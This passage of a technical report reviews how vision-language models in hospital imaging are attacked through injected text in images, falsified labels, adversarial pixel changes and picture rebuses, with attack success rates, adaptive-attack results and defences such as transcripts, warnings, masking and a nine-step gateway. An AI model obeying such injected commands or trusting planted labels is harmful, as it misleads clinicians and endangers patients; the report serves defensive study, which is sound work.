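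Dyslexify protects only the class token, but many VLMs that can read documents also pass the tokens for individual patches to the language model, and those tokens can carry text information. Blocking the patch tokens may not be enough either, as *Vision Token Masking Alone Cannot Prevent PHI Leakage in Medical Document OCR* (2025) concludes for patient identifiers. Steinberg and Gal tried to suppress reading inside VLMs, which worked well in one model but damaged spatial reasoning in another.

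Dyslexify is therefore better suited to narrow tools than to general assistants. It might suit the encoder that the skin-lesion agent used to search for similar cases, because that encoder never has to read text, but nobody has reported testing Dyslexify there. A hospital could use such an encoder for photographs and a separate VLM for documents. It would have to route images reliably, because Dyslexify would not protect a photograph sent to the document model by mistake. The hospital would also need an encoder whose internals it can change.

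## Extracted text as a separate input, and attacks that text controls miss

Masking a label also removes any useful information in it. Some designs instead transcribe the text in an image, filter the transcript, and give it to the model as a separate input marked as untrusted. For an ultrasound frame labelled "LT BREAST", the model would receive the picture, those words as text, and a warning not to follow any instructions in the text.

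Software can handle a transcript more easily than pixels. It can delete a suspicious sentence, keep the rest for an audit, or attach a trust label that stays with the words through later steps. But if the model still receives the original image, it can also read the same text there without the trust label. If software has masked the text in the pixels, the model gets the text only from the transcript. A hospital can also withhold the transcript from the model and send it only to the program that compares the image's label with the physician's order.

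### Transcripts and warnings against injected commands

In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) tested transcripts alongside simpler defences. They gave each model 100 scanned document pages, with a harmless question about each, and added a line of text to every page to try to make the model call a tool. An attack succeeded only if the model called the exact tool, with the exact values, that the attacker wanted. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

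| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 47 | 85 |
| Prompt: treat text in images as data | 36 | 11 | 14 |
| Prompt: call only tools the user requests | 46 | 8 | 18 |
| Low-quality JPEG compression | 21 | 24 | 65 |
| Blurring, by halving the resolution and restoring it | 4 | 25 | 57 |
| Filtered transcript | 38 | 19 | 46 |
| Filtered transcript with a warning | 32 | 3 | 16 |
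| Unfiltered transcript between warnings | 21 | 6 | 5 |

The filtered transcript alone was a weak defence, especially for GPT-5.5. GPT-5-mini extracted the text and left out any injections it detected, but the model that answered the question still received the original image, which contained the attacker's text.

Much of the benefit seems to come from the warnings. Adding a warning to the filtered transcript lowered the ASR from 19% to 3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 46% to 16% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For GPT-5.5 and Gemini, prompting the model to treat image text as data, without any transcript, worked about as well as the filtered transcript and warning together.

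Placing the unfiltered transcript between two warnings gave the most consistent results. This may have worked because the model saw the attacker's line marked as untrusted, whereas a filtered transcript omits that line. Chen and colleagues did not test an unfiltered transcript without warnings, so their experiment can't confirm this explanation.

These figures do not measure how well removing text would work, because every defence left the text in the image, even if compression or blurring made it less clear. They also do not measure how well the defences would work against an attacker who had prepared for them, because the attacks were designed for undefended models and not adapted to the defences.

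The attacks were also all commands, so the results may not apply to false statements. Defensive prompts only partly helped against false statements in the brain scan tests by Akbasli and colleagues. Telling the model to ignore all text in an image would make it ignore useful text too, such as the side marker on an X-ray. The test images in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) include other helpful text, such as a notice that the paint on a table is still wet.

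### Why a transcript can be riskier than the picture

Extraction can make an injected command more effective, because some models obey typed text more readily than text in a picture. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, inserted commands into 191 documents and gave each document to six models, once as text and once as page images. Each command told the model to add a marker after its answer, to put the answer in a certain format, or to replace the answer with a fixed phrase. The table shows the percentage of times the models obeyed two of these commands.

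| Model | Add a marker: text | Add a marker: image | Replace the answer: text | Replace the answer: image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8 | 5.0 | 98.7 | 78.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.0 | 0.0 | 29.5 | 1.1 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.0 | 47.3 | 30.6 | 0.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.1 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.9 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 0.0 |

The researchers then replaced the page images with OCR transcripts for Qwen3-VL-8B. On the 89 documents they could compare, Qwen followed commands to add a marker or change the format 1.1% of the time from page images, 41.8% from transcripts, and 71.0% from the original text. It followed commands in the transcripts even though the system prompt gave a general warning to treat the documents as untrusted. Correcting the OCR mistakes within the commands made little difference to how often Qwen followed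 them, so a transcript with errors can still contain a working command.

Difficulty reading the images does not fully explain the gap. Liu and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to transcribe commands that told it to add a marker. It copied 91% of them correctly from page images but followed only 38%. GPT-5-nano copied 52% correctly and followed none. A hospital that tests whether its model can read a label therefore learns little about whether the model would follow a command in the same place.

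*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap to training. Developers teach models to follow instructions mostly with typed examples, while images usually appear in training as content to describe. When the researchers trained three open models to follow harmless instructions shown as images, commands injected through images succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often. Future models that learn to operate computers from screenshots could therefore lose some of this protection.

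The researchers use the gap as a defence by turning untrusted text into images before the model reads it. Transcribing a medical image does the reverse, because it turns the words in the image into text, which models are more likely to follow. The researchers' method doesn't protect against untrusted content that is already an image, so a hospital could use it for a referral letter but not for a scan.

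Chen and colleagues found that transcripts lowered the risk, whereas Liu and colleagues found that they could raise it. The two experiments used different models and different methods. Chen and colleagues added the transcript to an image whose text they had optimised to work as part of a picture, so the undefended models were highly vulnerable. Liu and colleagues replaced the image with the transcript and used simpler commands that Qwen rarely obeyed when they appeared in an image.

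Extraction is therefore most likely to raise the risk when the model rarely follows instructions written in images, the filter misses the command, and the transcript enters the prompt as free text. OCR on a contrast-enhanced copy could also turn faint words that the model would have missed into clear type. A transcript from such a copy should go to the checking software or a person, not to the VLM.

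Filters for injected text could block this route, but their results vary widely. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues compared three on typed documents containing injected commands. With GPT-5.4 mini, the attack success rate was 82.1% both without a filter and with PromptLocate, which tries to delete the injected passage. It was 64.3% with DataSentinel, which blocks suspicious documents, and 32.1% with DataFilter, which rewrites them. DataFilter also lowered the model's score on ordinary questions from 98% to 88%. If a filter changed an "L" or removed a "no" from the text in a medical image, the error could be as harmful as the attack.

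Sending the model fixed fields is safer than sending it free text. Software could read the side from an ultrasound label, compare it with the order, and send only "left", "right" or "unknown". Like the fixed-format answers in FIDES, these values cannot carry a command, but they can still be wrong.

Hiding text inside the model is not a reliable substitute for masking it in the image. On pages where Qwen often obeyed the commands, Liu and colleagues blocked the language model from using the visual tokens at the command's position. This kind of block completely stopped typed commands, but commands in images still made Qwen add a marker 47% of the time, down from 53%, because the vision encoder had already spread information about the command to other tokens on the page. Masking software should therefore change the pixels before the encoder processes them.

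### When the model trusts the transcript more than the image

A false statement can mislead a model without instructing it to do anything, if the model accepts the statement as evidence. *Words or Vision* (2025) found that ten VLMs relied too heavily on text when it contradicted the image, a tendency it calls "blind faith in text". But *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) found that several models, including InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision, favored the image even when the task was to report the caption.

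Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, offer an explanation for both patterns. They propose that a model combines its prior belief with the strength of the evidence from each source, and that it gives each source a certain weight. A simplified version of the idea is

final odds = prior odds × (odds from image)^a × (odds from text)^b,

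where a and b are the weights. Suppose a tumour is as likely as not beforehand, the image favours a tumour by 3 to 1, and a label favours no tumour by 99 to 1. Even if the model gives the image twice the weight of the text (a = 2, b = 1), the final odds are 9 to 99, or 11 to 1 against a tumour. The model follows the label because the label is clear and the lesion is subtle, although it weights images more heavily.

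A transcript could strengthen the false evidence by making faint or messy writing clear. If the model also receives the original image, it may count one label as two pieces of evidence. The transcript may also differ from the text in the image, since Lee and colleagues showed that VLMs used for OCR sometimes correct what they read.

*The Legal OCR Trust Gap* (Mahfouz), presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, audited AI tools for legal documents. It tested two open models on 217 questions about contracts, giving them the image with and without a transcript. With a clean transcript, Qwen2.5-VL-7B corrected 34 answers but got 11 wrong that it had previously answered correctly, a net gain in accuracy of 10.6 percentage points. InternVL3-8B corrected 71 and lost 5, a net gain of 30.4 points.

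Mahfouz then changed three characters in numerical clauses of the transcripts and left the images correct. The gains were almost the same as before, at 10.1 and 29.5 points. The audit concludes that the models' fluent, confident answers did not depend on the image and that they treated altered transcripts as authoritative. The similar average gains do not show how often a model repeated an altered number, but they give no sign that the models checked the transcript against the image.

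Even accurate transcripts can do harm, sometimes in unexpected ways. On scanned forms, clean transcripts lowered accuracy by 5.2 points, while the models ignored scrambled ones. On Korean court documents, Korean transcripts lowered the share of Korean script in Qwen's answers from 84% to 33%, because the model began writing summaries in English.

Relying on the transcript is reasonable for a contract, where the answer is in the words, but it would do more harm with a radiograph, where the answer is usually in the anatomy. In earlier tests by Restrepo and colleagues, a patient's clinical text outweighed the scan, which suggests that this is a risk in medicine. A hospital could test for it by giving its model the same transcript with scans that show opposite findings. If the answers stay the same, the model isn't using the scans.

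None of these experiments combined a transcript with an image whose text had been masked. Masking would remove the duplicate text from the image, but a false sentence that passed the filter would still reach the model as typed text.

### Attackers who prepare for the defence

An adaptive attacker tests variations against a model or its defences and keeps whatever works. Success rates for fixed attacks can therefore make a defence look stronger than it is. Chen and colleagues found that reusing text from earlier successful attacks worked on Claude Opus 4.7 in 6% of cases, while adapting the text to each case worked in 47%. With the image defence from Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, no fixed attacks on GPT-5.4 mini succeeded in one benchmark, but adaptive attacks succeeded in 17.8% of cases.

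A few attempts can help an attacker. Liu and colleagues allowed up to eight prepared commands per document, which closed most of the gap between text and image attacks on Qwen and Gemini when the command was to add a marker or change the format. GPT-5-nano remained much more resistant to commands in images.

Marking content as untrusted also failed against an adaptive attacker in a simulation of OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can connect to chat channels. OpenClaw's prompts include a rule against following instructions in outside content, and warnings around messages from strangers. Chen and colleagues' best text attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.5 and succeeded in 32% of cases against Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the attacker could also send an image, the rates rose to 90% and 100% respectively. The researchers had optimised these attacks against the warnings, but they did not optimise attacks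 against the defences in their table.

Hospitals may rent the same commercial models as everyone else, so an attacker could practise on a private account without access to the hospital's system. When Chen and colleagues moved text optimised for one image to another image with a different question, it still worked in 30% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Text optimised for Claude Opus 4.7 worked in 20% and 39% of cases on those two models, respectively.

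Models also differed in how clear the text had to be for an attack to work. At the lowest contrast tested, attacks on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 never succeeded, but 77% of those on Gemini did, compared with 85% at full contrast. With letters 8 pixels tall, the success rate was 5% for GPT-5.5, 7% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 76% for Gemini. A hospital that changes models should therefore test its text detector again.

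### Pixel changes that mislead without letters

An attacker can avoid text detection by making small changes to many pixels. These changes look like faint noise to a person but can alter how a vision encoder represents the image. They contain no letter shapes to detect, so the transcript of the altered image would normally match the original's.

Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, developed MedFocusLeak, an attack of this kind on medical images. It alters only areas away from the main finding and changes each colour value by at most 16 on a scale of 255, or about 6% of the full range. The attacker computes the changes on freely available models, expecting the same changes to mislead other models.

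The researchers used 1,000 images of six types. Another AI model compared each answer before and after the attack and gave the change a score from 0 to 1, with high scores for changes that were plausible but medically important. These scores are the study's main measure, and the table shows their averages, not success rates.

| Image type | InternVL-8B | BioMedLlama-Vision | MedVLM-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
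|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Dermoscopy | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Mammography | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| MRI | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Ultrasound | 0.77 | – | 0.35 | 0.52 | – |
| CT | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.47 |

The paper labels the two missing values "predicted". BioMedLlama-Vision and MedVLM-R1 are medical models, so medical training did not reliably protect against the attack.

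The scores for Gemini and GPT-5 would overstate the harm if read as error rates. The judging model was told to give 0.2 to 0.3 to answers whose clinical meaning had not changed, so an average of 0.46 does not mean that 46% of diagnoses were wrong. A classification test with 100 chest X-rays is easier to interpret because the researchers counted wrong classes. In that test, the attack's success rate on BioMedLlama-Vision exceeded 90%.

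Three medical interns, supervised by a senior expert, rated how well the altered images preserved the originals' quality. The average was 3.5 out of 5, where 5 means indistinguishable from the original and 3 means noticeably changed but still interpretable. These ratings do not clearly support the paper's claim that the changes are imperceptible. Limiting the changes to 4 levels instead of 16 would make them harder to see, but it lowered the score for Gemini 2.5 Pro from 0.48 to 0.33.

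A second paper, *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), includes a smaller medical case study with GPT-4.1. In its example, the model's diagnosis of an image changed from lung opacity to COVID-19 after the attack. The model reported high confidence both times, so the answer showed no sign of the attack.

Cleaning the image may weaken such attacks. Ghosh and colleagues tried adding random noise and using an image-cleaning program called ComDefend. With these defences, the attack scored about 0.51 on the open model QwenVL-7B and 0.32 on BioMedLlama-Vision, compared with 0.75 and 0.68 in the main test. The hospital would have to check that the cleaning doesn't remove small findings such as calcifications.

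Cropping could also help, because MedFocusLeak needs background to alter. Pathology slides have little background, so the researchers expect the attack to work less well on them. However, what they count as background can include healthy tissue, which a hospital can't simply crop out.

### Wrong diagnoses and exact commands

Chen and colleagues also tested three attacks that compute pixel changes on open models and transfer them to other models. Two never succeeded. The third, CoTTA, had a highest success rate of 10%, for getting Gemini 3.1 Pro to call a tool. The attackers' goals differed from those in the medical tests, so these results don't necessarily contradict the medical ones.

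An attacker has to control a model's output much more precisely to trigger a tool than to cause a wrong diagnosis. A medical attacker may be satisfied with any plausible wrong diagnosis, and if the model must choose among four diagnoses, three are wrong. To trigger a tool, the model has to produce one exact sequence of tokens, and a single wrong character in the tool's name can make the call fail. With a vocabulary of N tokens, there are N^L possible sequences of length L. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and a call of 20 tokens give about 10^103 sequences, though they are far from equally likely.

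Chen and colleagues suggest this is one reason their pixel attacks transferred so poorly. Small differences between models could spoil an exact command but still leave a diagnosis wrong. The measures also differ, since a judge's score gives partial credit and a tool call either works or doesn't. The low transfer rates therefore offer some reassurance about unauthorised actions, which a policy on tool calls can also block, but very little about the diagnosis.

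### Instructions conveyed by pictures

Pictures can also convey an instruction without words. NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* shows models reading a row of simple pictures as a rebus puzzle and turning it into code or a command to delete a file. OCR and keyword filters miss such an instruction because the pictures contain no text.

These demonstrations come from a company's security team and include no success rates or medical images, so they show only that the attack is possible. A row of unrelated pictures would stand out on a CT slice, though less so in a patient's photograph or a screenshot. In medical images, a misplaced arrow or pair of calipers may be a more realistic problem, since it can suggest a finding without text. NVIDIA recommends checking the model's output and requiring confirmation before sensitive actions.

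Integrity checks are better suited to attacks that contain no text, because a scanner's signature reveals any later change to the pixels.

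## Running the controls in a hospital

A hospital needs several controls because a scanner's signature cannot show that the sonographer typed the wrong label, and a text detector cannot find an edit that contains no letters. It has to run them in an order that keeps one step from destroying data that a later step needs. It also needs staff to handle the alarms, most of which will be false.

### The pipeline in order

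A gateway between the PACS and the VLM could handle every image in nine steps.

1. Verify the source. The gateway checks any signature or Content Credential, confirms which parts of the file it covers, and gives the image a trust label.
2. Keep the original. The gateway stores an exact copy of the file with its digest.
3. Render the image as the model will receive it, in its final format, size and display window.
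4. Scan the rendered file for text, along with the full-resolution image and a contrast-enhanced copy.
5. Route the image by rule. Depending on the trust label and the scan result, the image goes to the model, to sanitisation or to a person.
6. Sanitise a copy if the rules call for it, and scan that copy again.
7. Log both versions, with the trust label, the detected text and the masked areas.
8. Query the model, after checking that the file's digest still matches the log.
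9. Show the clinician the original image and any flag beside the model's answer.

Verifying the signature and storing the image come first because almost any later change to the image invalidates the signature. The scan for text comes after rendering because rendering can draw overlay text into the picture, and shrinking the picture can change which text is readable.

Routing comes before sanitisation because masking is wrong for some images, such as one with a sentence across a lesion. The second scan checks for words the mask missed.

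The log entry has to exist before the model answers, so that every answer in the patient's record can be traced to its image. *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for manufacturers, similarly recommends that devices store security logs elsewhere and preserve evidence for later investigation. If staff find a planted sentence, they can search the log for the same wording or sender and may find earlier images that nobody questioned.

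### Three images through the pipeline

Suppose the hospital's own scanner produces a chest CT of 300 slices. The scan's signature is valid and covers both the pixels and the patient's identity, so the gateway labels the scan as verified in-house. The gateway renders the slices without overlays, and the detector finds a letter-like shape on one of them. CT slices normally contain no text, so the gateway holds the study for a reviewer, who sees that the shape is a row of surgical clips and releases the study. The model then drafts a report, and an agent may order a follow-up test from the approved list.

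If the shape had been real text, the valid signature would have shown that the text was already there when the scanner signed the file. Investigators could then have started at the scanner's console and checked the network later.

The second image is a breast ultrasound frame on a disc from a clinic the hospital can't verify. The gateway keeps an exact copy and labels the frame an unverified import. The detector finds text all around the edge, as it would on almost any ultrasound frame, so software transcribes the text and compares it with the physician's order. The name and side match, but a typed note beside the mass describes it as a known cyst. The note may be true, and nothing in the file can confirm or refute it.

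The gateway masks the name and the note on a copy, leaves the side label and the depth scale, and sends that copy to the model. The model's draft can't trigger any action. A radiologist reads the original with the note visible and can ask the clinic where the diagnosis came from. If the note ran across the mass, the gateway would withhold the frame from the model, and the hospital might need to repeat the examination.

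The third image is a patient's phone photograph of a mole, which arrives through the upload portal without a Content Credential. The gateway records the receipt, deletes the metadata from the model's copy, and finds faint text on the lesion in the contrast-enhanced version. Under the policy, every patient upload is held before the model reads it, so a nurse sees the flag first. The nurse can ask for a new photograph, which takes the patient a minute, whereas repeating a CT costs money and exposes the patient to more radiation. If the second photograph also has text on the lesion, the patient should come to the clinic.

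### How many alarms are real

Suppose the hospital sends 1,000 images a day to the model and one in 10,000 contains injected text. Nobody knows the true rate, so this is only an illustration. With the rates from the skin-photograph test, 83% detection and 5% false flags, the detector raises about 50 false alarms a day. It catches 0.083 injected images a day, or one every 12 days. If p is the share of injected images, d the detection rate and f the false flag rate, then

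alarms per true detection = 1 + f(1 − p) / (d × p),

which gives about 600. At one minute per alarm, staff spend 50 minutes a day on checks and about ten hours for every injected image they find.

The share of alarms that are real depends mainly on how rare injections are. If one image in 1,000 contained injected text, one alarm in 61 would be real. At one in 10,000, the detector would have to flag fewer than one clean image in 1,300 for a tenth of its alarms to be real.

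A hospital can give people fewer alarms to check by having them review only those on images from outside the hospital. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 daily images come from outside and contain 90% of the injections. Alternatively, software can compare the detected text with what each device is expected to print and dismiss the alarm if they match. Suppose this dismisses 80% of the false alarms but also 5% of the real ones.

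| Alarms that people check | False alarms a day | Alarms per true detection | Injected images missed a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | about 600 | 6 |
| Outside images only | 5 | 68 | 9 |
| All, minus expected device text | 10 | 128 | 8 |
| Outside images only, minus expected device text | 1 | 15 | 11 |

The combined rule cuts the work by 98% and misses about five more injected images a year, out of roughly 37. Most hospitals would probably accept that trade, because staff who get 50 false alarms a day are unlikely to check them all carefully. The gateway should still scan and log in-house images so that staff can search them after an incident.

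Restricting the checks to outside images improves the ratio of true detections to false alarms only if injections are concentrated in those images. If injections were spread evenly, the hospital would have 5 false alarms a day and one true detection every 120 days, which is again about one true detection per 600 false alarms. Wrong labels typed by the hospital's own staff would make a more even spread likelier. Matching expected text has a different weakness, because an attacker can imitate a scanner's usual wording and position.

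The calculation also treats every image as a separate case. With 5% false flags per slice, a clean CT of 300 slices would produce about 15 false alarms. If false flags were independent, flagging only 5% of clean studies would require a false flag rate of roughly one slice in 6,000. The required rate is less strict in practice because neighbouring slices look alike, so false flags cluster. But a threshold set for single photographs would still delay nearly every CT, and one that flagged fewer slices would miss more faint text.

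### What a human reviewer can catch

Many safeguards end with a person checking the image or the draft report. The reviewer can't see stealth text on an ordinary display, so looking at the original image is not enough. The reviewer also has to notice when the model's answer is wrong, but people tend to accept advice from a machine, a habit known as automation bias.

Dratsch and colleagues made the clearest measurement in 2023, when they asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested BI-RADS category (the standard grade of suspicion in breast imaging) that they believed came from a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and that 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows the percentage of mammograms that the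 radiologists rated correctly.

| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

The review warns against applying these figures directly to practice, because the AI system was simulated. Real tools may also be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, which could make readers trust them more.

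*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that false AI findings influenced inexperienced readers most. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers chose the rating "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without AI and in 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Each group had too few readings to show that very experienced readers are unaffected by false AI findings.

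A pathology trial had more favourable results. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists reviewed the same cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. With AI, they were more accurate overall, but they gave 93 answers that matched a wrong AI output. For 81 of these, their unassisted answer had also been wrong, so the AI turned a right answer into a wrong one only 12 times.

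The pathology result may not apply to injected text. An ordinary AI model often fails on cases that are also hard for people, which would explain the 81 answers. False text can make a model fail on an obvious tumour that the clinician would have recognised alone. Such a mistake is easier to notice, but relying on the model also does more harm when the clinician would otherwise have been right. None of these studies showed clinicians answers from a model that embedded text had misled.

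A missed finding is harder to catch than an invented one because nothing in the draft points the reader to it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites research in which wrong prompts from older detection software made readers miss cancers they had found unaided. There is no direct evidence for ultrasound, because no experiment has yet given sonographers deliberately wrong AI suggestions during live scanning, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a guide for sonographers.

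### What the reviewer should see

General warnings do little to stop clinicians from following wrong advice, so a banner stating that AI wrote the draft is unlikely to protect the patient. The sonographers' guide reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. *Source-Dependent Deference* describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy regardless of the label.

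Two other measures have better support. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), in its summary of earlier research, reports that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before they see it. It also reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Unlike a long written justification of a diagnosis, a box around a word meets that condition, because a reader can confirm in seconds that the word is there.

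The approval screen could therefore work as follows.

1. The clinician first sees the original image at full resolution, with its source class and any failed check, and records a brief impression.
2. The screen then shows the model's draft and highlights any difference from that impression.
3. Beside the draft, it shows the exact file the model received, with outlines around masked or filled areas.
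4. If the detector found text, the screen shows an enlarged, contrast-enhanced view of it and the transcript, marked as unverified.

Recording an impression takes time, and a radiologist with a full worklist may enter the same few words for every patient. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) describes automation bias as most dangerous under time pressure and recommends documented confirmation before AI output enters the medical record. A hospital could require a recorded impression only for images that are flagged or have a low trust label, where the extra time is most useful.

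Trained technicians can also check the alarms, for example by confirming that a flagged shape is a ruler. Radiologists then need to review only the few images where the text is relevant to the diagnosis.

According to *Trusting the Tool*, false alarms often lead people to stop using an aid. When true alarms are rare, a technician who has dismissed hundreds of false ones may dismiss a real one too. The hospital can add known test images to the queue, perhaps one a day, and count how many the technicians catch. This gives the technicians practice and gives the hospital a staff detection rate it otherwise wouldn't have. The test files should have DICOM's Synthetic Data flag so that software can keep them out of patients' records, but the review screen should hide the flag.

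### Delays and emergencies

The gateway should work on a copy of each scan so that it never holds up the original on its way to the radiologist. If a patient with a suspected stroke has a CT at night, the scan goes straight to the PACS and the radiologist opens it at once. A false alarm at the gateway then delays only the model's draft. If the gateway breaks down, the model stops receiving scans, but radiologists can still open them.

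An emergency bypass should let staff read the scan without the model, rather than let the model read an unchecked scan. Pressure to skip the checks will be greatest when the patient is very ill and the scan comes from outside the hospital, which is also when a misled model could do the most harm. If a hospital allows an unchecked query, the software should mark the answer as unchecked, block all actions based on it, and queue the image for a check the same day.

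If a hospital uses a model to sort the radiologist's worklist, holding an image can delay care indirectly. A held image should keep the place it would have had without the model. The hospital could also let the model move an outside scan up the list but never down, so that embedded text with a false statement that there is no haemorrhage can't send the scan to the bottom. A false statement that there is a haemorrhage would still move other patients back, though probably for less time.

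The FDA's cybersecurity guidance advises manufacturers to weigh benefit and risk before a device changes its normal function in response to a security event. Its background section cites a 2020 ransomware attack that forced a German hospital to divert patients, an example of the harm that delay can cause.

### Software updates that move text

A scanner's software update can move the patient's name a few centimetres on the image. A fixed mask then covers tissue and leaves the name visible, and a program that matches expected text flags every frame.

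Because a software update can change where a scanner places text on its images, the gateway can tie each template to a software version as well as a scanner model. Images with an unknown version go to a person for review until someone has checked the template. The FDA recommends that manufacturers let authorised users get machine-readable information about software changes, which would make this check easier to automate. After each planned update, a technician can also scan a test object and compare the new layout with the old one.

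Tracking the number of alarms per scanner is a useful backup. If a machine that normally causes two alarms a day causes 90, an update is the likely reason. A sudden fall in alarms deserves attention too, because the detector may have stopped working on that scanner's files.

The model changes as well, so the hospital should repeat its tests whenever the provider replaces it. If the provider can replace the model without notice, the hospital should ask for a version that will not change.

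### Public chatbots outside the pipeline

A physician who photographs a screen and uploads the picture to a public chatbot bypasses all nine steps, and the hospital has no copy of what the chatbot received. If the physician then types the chatbot's answer into the record, later software will treat it as a clinician's own finding, even if the answer was based on a false label in the image.

Blocking chatbot websites on hospital computers helps, but staff can still use them on their private phones. An approved tool that is nearly as quick as a public chatbot would probably help more, which is another reason to minimize false alarms and holds. Under staff rules, clinicians should note in the record when a public chatbot contributed to a finding, and they should not be penalized for disclosing it. A colleague can then recheck the original image.

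To train staff, an instructor can show a model the same test image with a correct label, a wrong label and no label, and let the staff watch the diagnosis change.

### Testing the model on sanitised images

A manufacturer's accuracy figures apply to the kind of images it tested the model on. If the hospital's gateway then masks text, resizes the picture or fills gaps, those figures may no longer hold. The hospital has to test the model on the images its own pipeline produces.

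A good test runs the model on three versions of each patient's images: the original, a copy with the text masked, and a copy with a text-free patch of the same size masked in a similar place. If accuracy falls on both masked copies, the masks are probably hiding anatomy or creating misleading edges. If it falls only when the text is masked, the model was relying on the text, as the models in the pathology study did with slide labels.

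A fall of the second kind doesn't always mean the model is faulty. A model needs the side marker to name the correct knee, so the hospital should restore that information, for example as a fixed field taken from the imaging order. But if the model needs a written diagnosis to find the tumour, the hospital shouldn't use the model for that task.

Masking can harm some patients without changing average accuracy. For example, if it turns six right answers into wrong ones and six wrong answers into right ones, accuracy stays the same but six patients are worse off. The hospital should therefore count the changes in each direction and have a radiologist look at every finding that disappeared. Even if masking changes no findings in 300 images, the true rate of change could still be about 1%. The sample should include enough images from each type of scanner, as well as findings next to or under text,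 which a random selection might miss.

The hospital can use the same images to test security. It adds false labels in several sizes and positions, runs the whole pipeline, and counts how many wrong answers reach the approval screen. Tests of single components can't provide this number, because the next step may catch a failure in the one before it.

### What the rules require

Neither the FDA's list of recommended security controls nor Article 15 of the EU AI Act, the main European provision on the security of high-risk AI, mentions prompt injection or text in images, but both contain general recommendations or duties that would cover much of the problem.

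In the United States, software that analyses medical images is normally a medical device. The law exempts some decision-support programs, but Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* explains that the exemption does not cover software intended to process or analyse a medical image.

The FDA issued its current cybersecurity guidance in February 2026 and applies it to devices that contain AI. The guidance isn't binding, although US law does require manufacturers of devices that can connect to the internet to maintain security processes, supply patches and list their software components. The guidance recommends that devices verify where outside data came from and whether anyone has altered it. It also states that cryptographic checks "do not verify data validity", so a correctly signed ultrasound frame can still be labeled with the wrong side of the body. It recommends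 checking that outside data has the expected format and that values fall within safe ranges, but a scan with a false sentence on it would pass both checks.

The FDA lists algorithm changes that don't alter the software's architecture or connections among those unlikely to affect cybersecurity. Retraining a VLM could fit that description but still change how readily the model follows text in an image. A manufacturer should test for this even if it considers the update routine.

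The FDA's guidance specifically for AI devices was still unfinished in 2026. Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*, describes a 67-page draft that covers a product's whole life. The agency was still reviewing comments on the draft in spring 2026, according to MedTech Dive. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027.

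In August 2026, the FDA (2026) also published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper sets no requirements. The FDA paper proposes matching scrutiny to a device's clinical significance and autonomy. It also raises the question of how manufacturers should monitor the general-purpose model their product is built on. Hospitals face the same question when a supplier builds on another company's model.

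The EU provision, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised people to change their outputs. Their safeguards must address, where appropriate, "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". This wording covers a sentence that an attacker plants on a scan, but not a pathologist's mistaken label, which nobody designed to mislead. The article separately requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise in their surroundings, particularly through contact with people, and a mistaken label could reasonably count as one. It also requires providers to declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use.

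These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start date to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. MedTech Europe (2026), the industry's association, confirms that the 2028 date applies to medical technologies. For most systems already on the market by then, the duties begin only if the manufacturer significantly changes the design. A hospital could therefore use an older VLM product for years without Article 15 applying to it.

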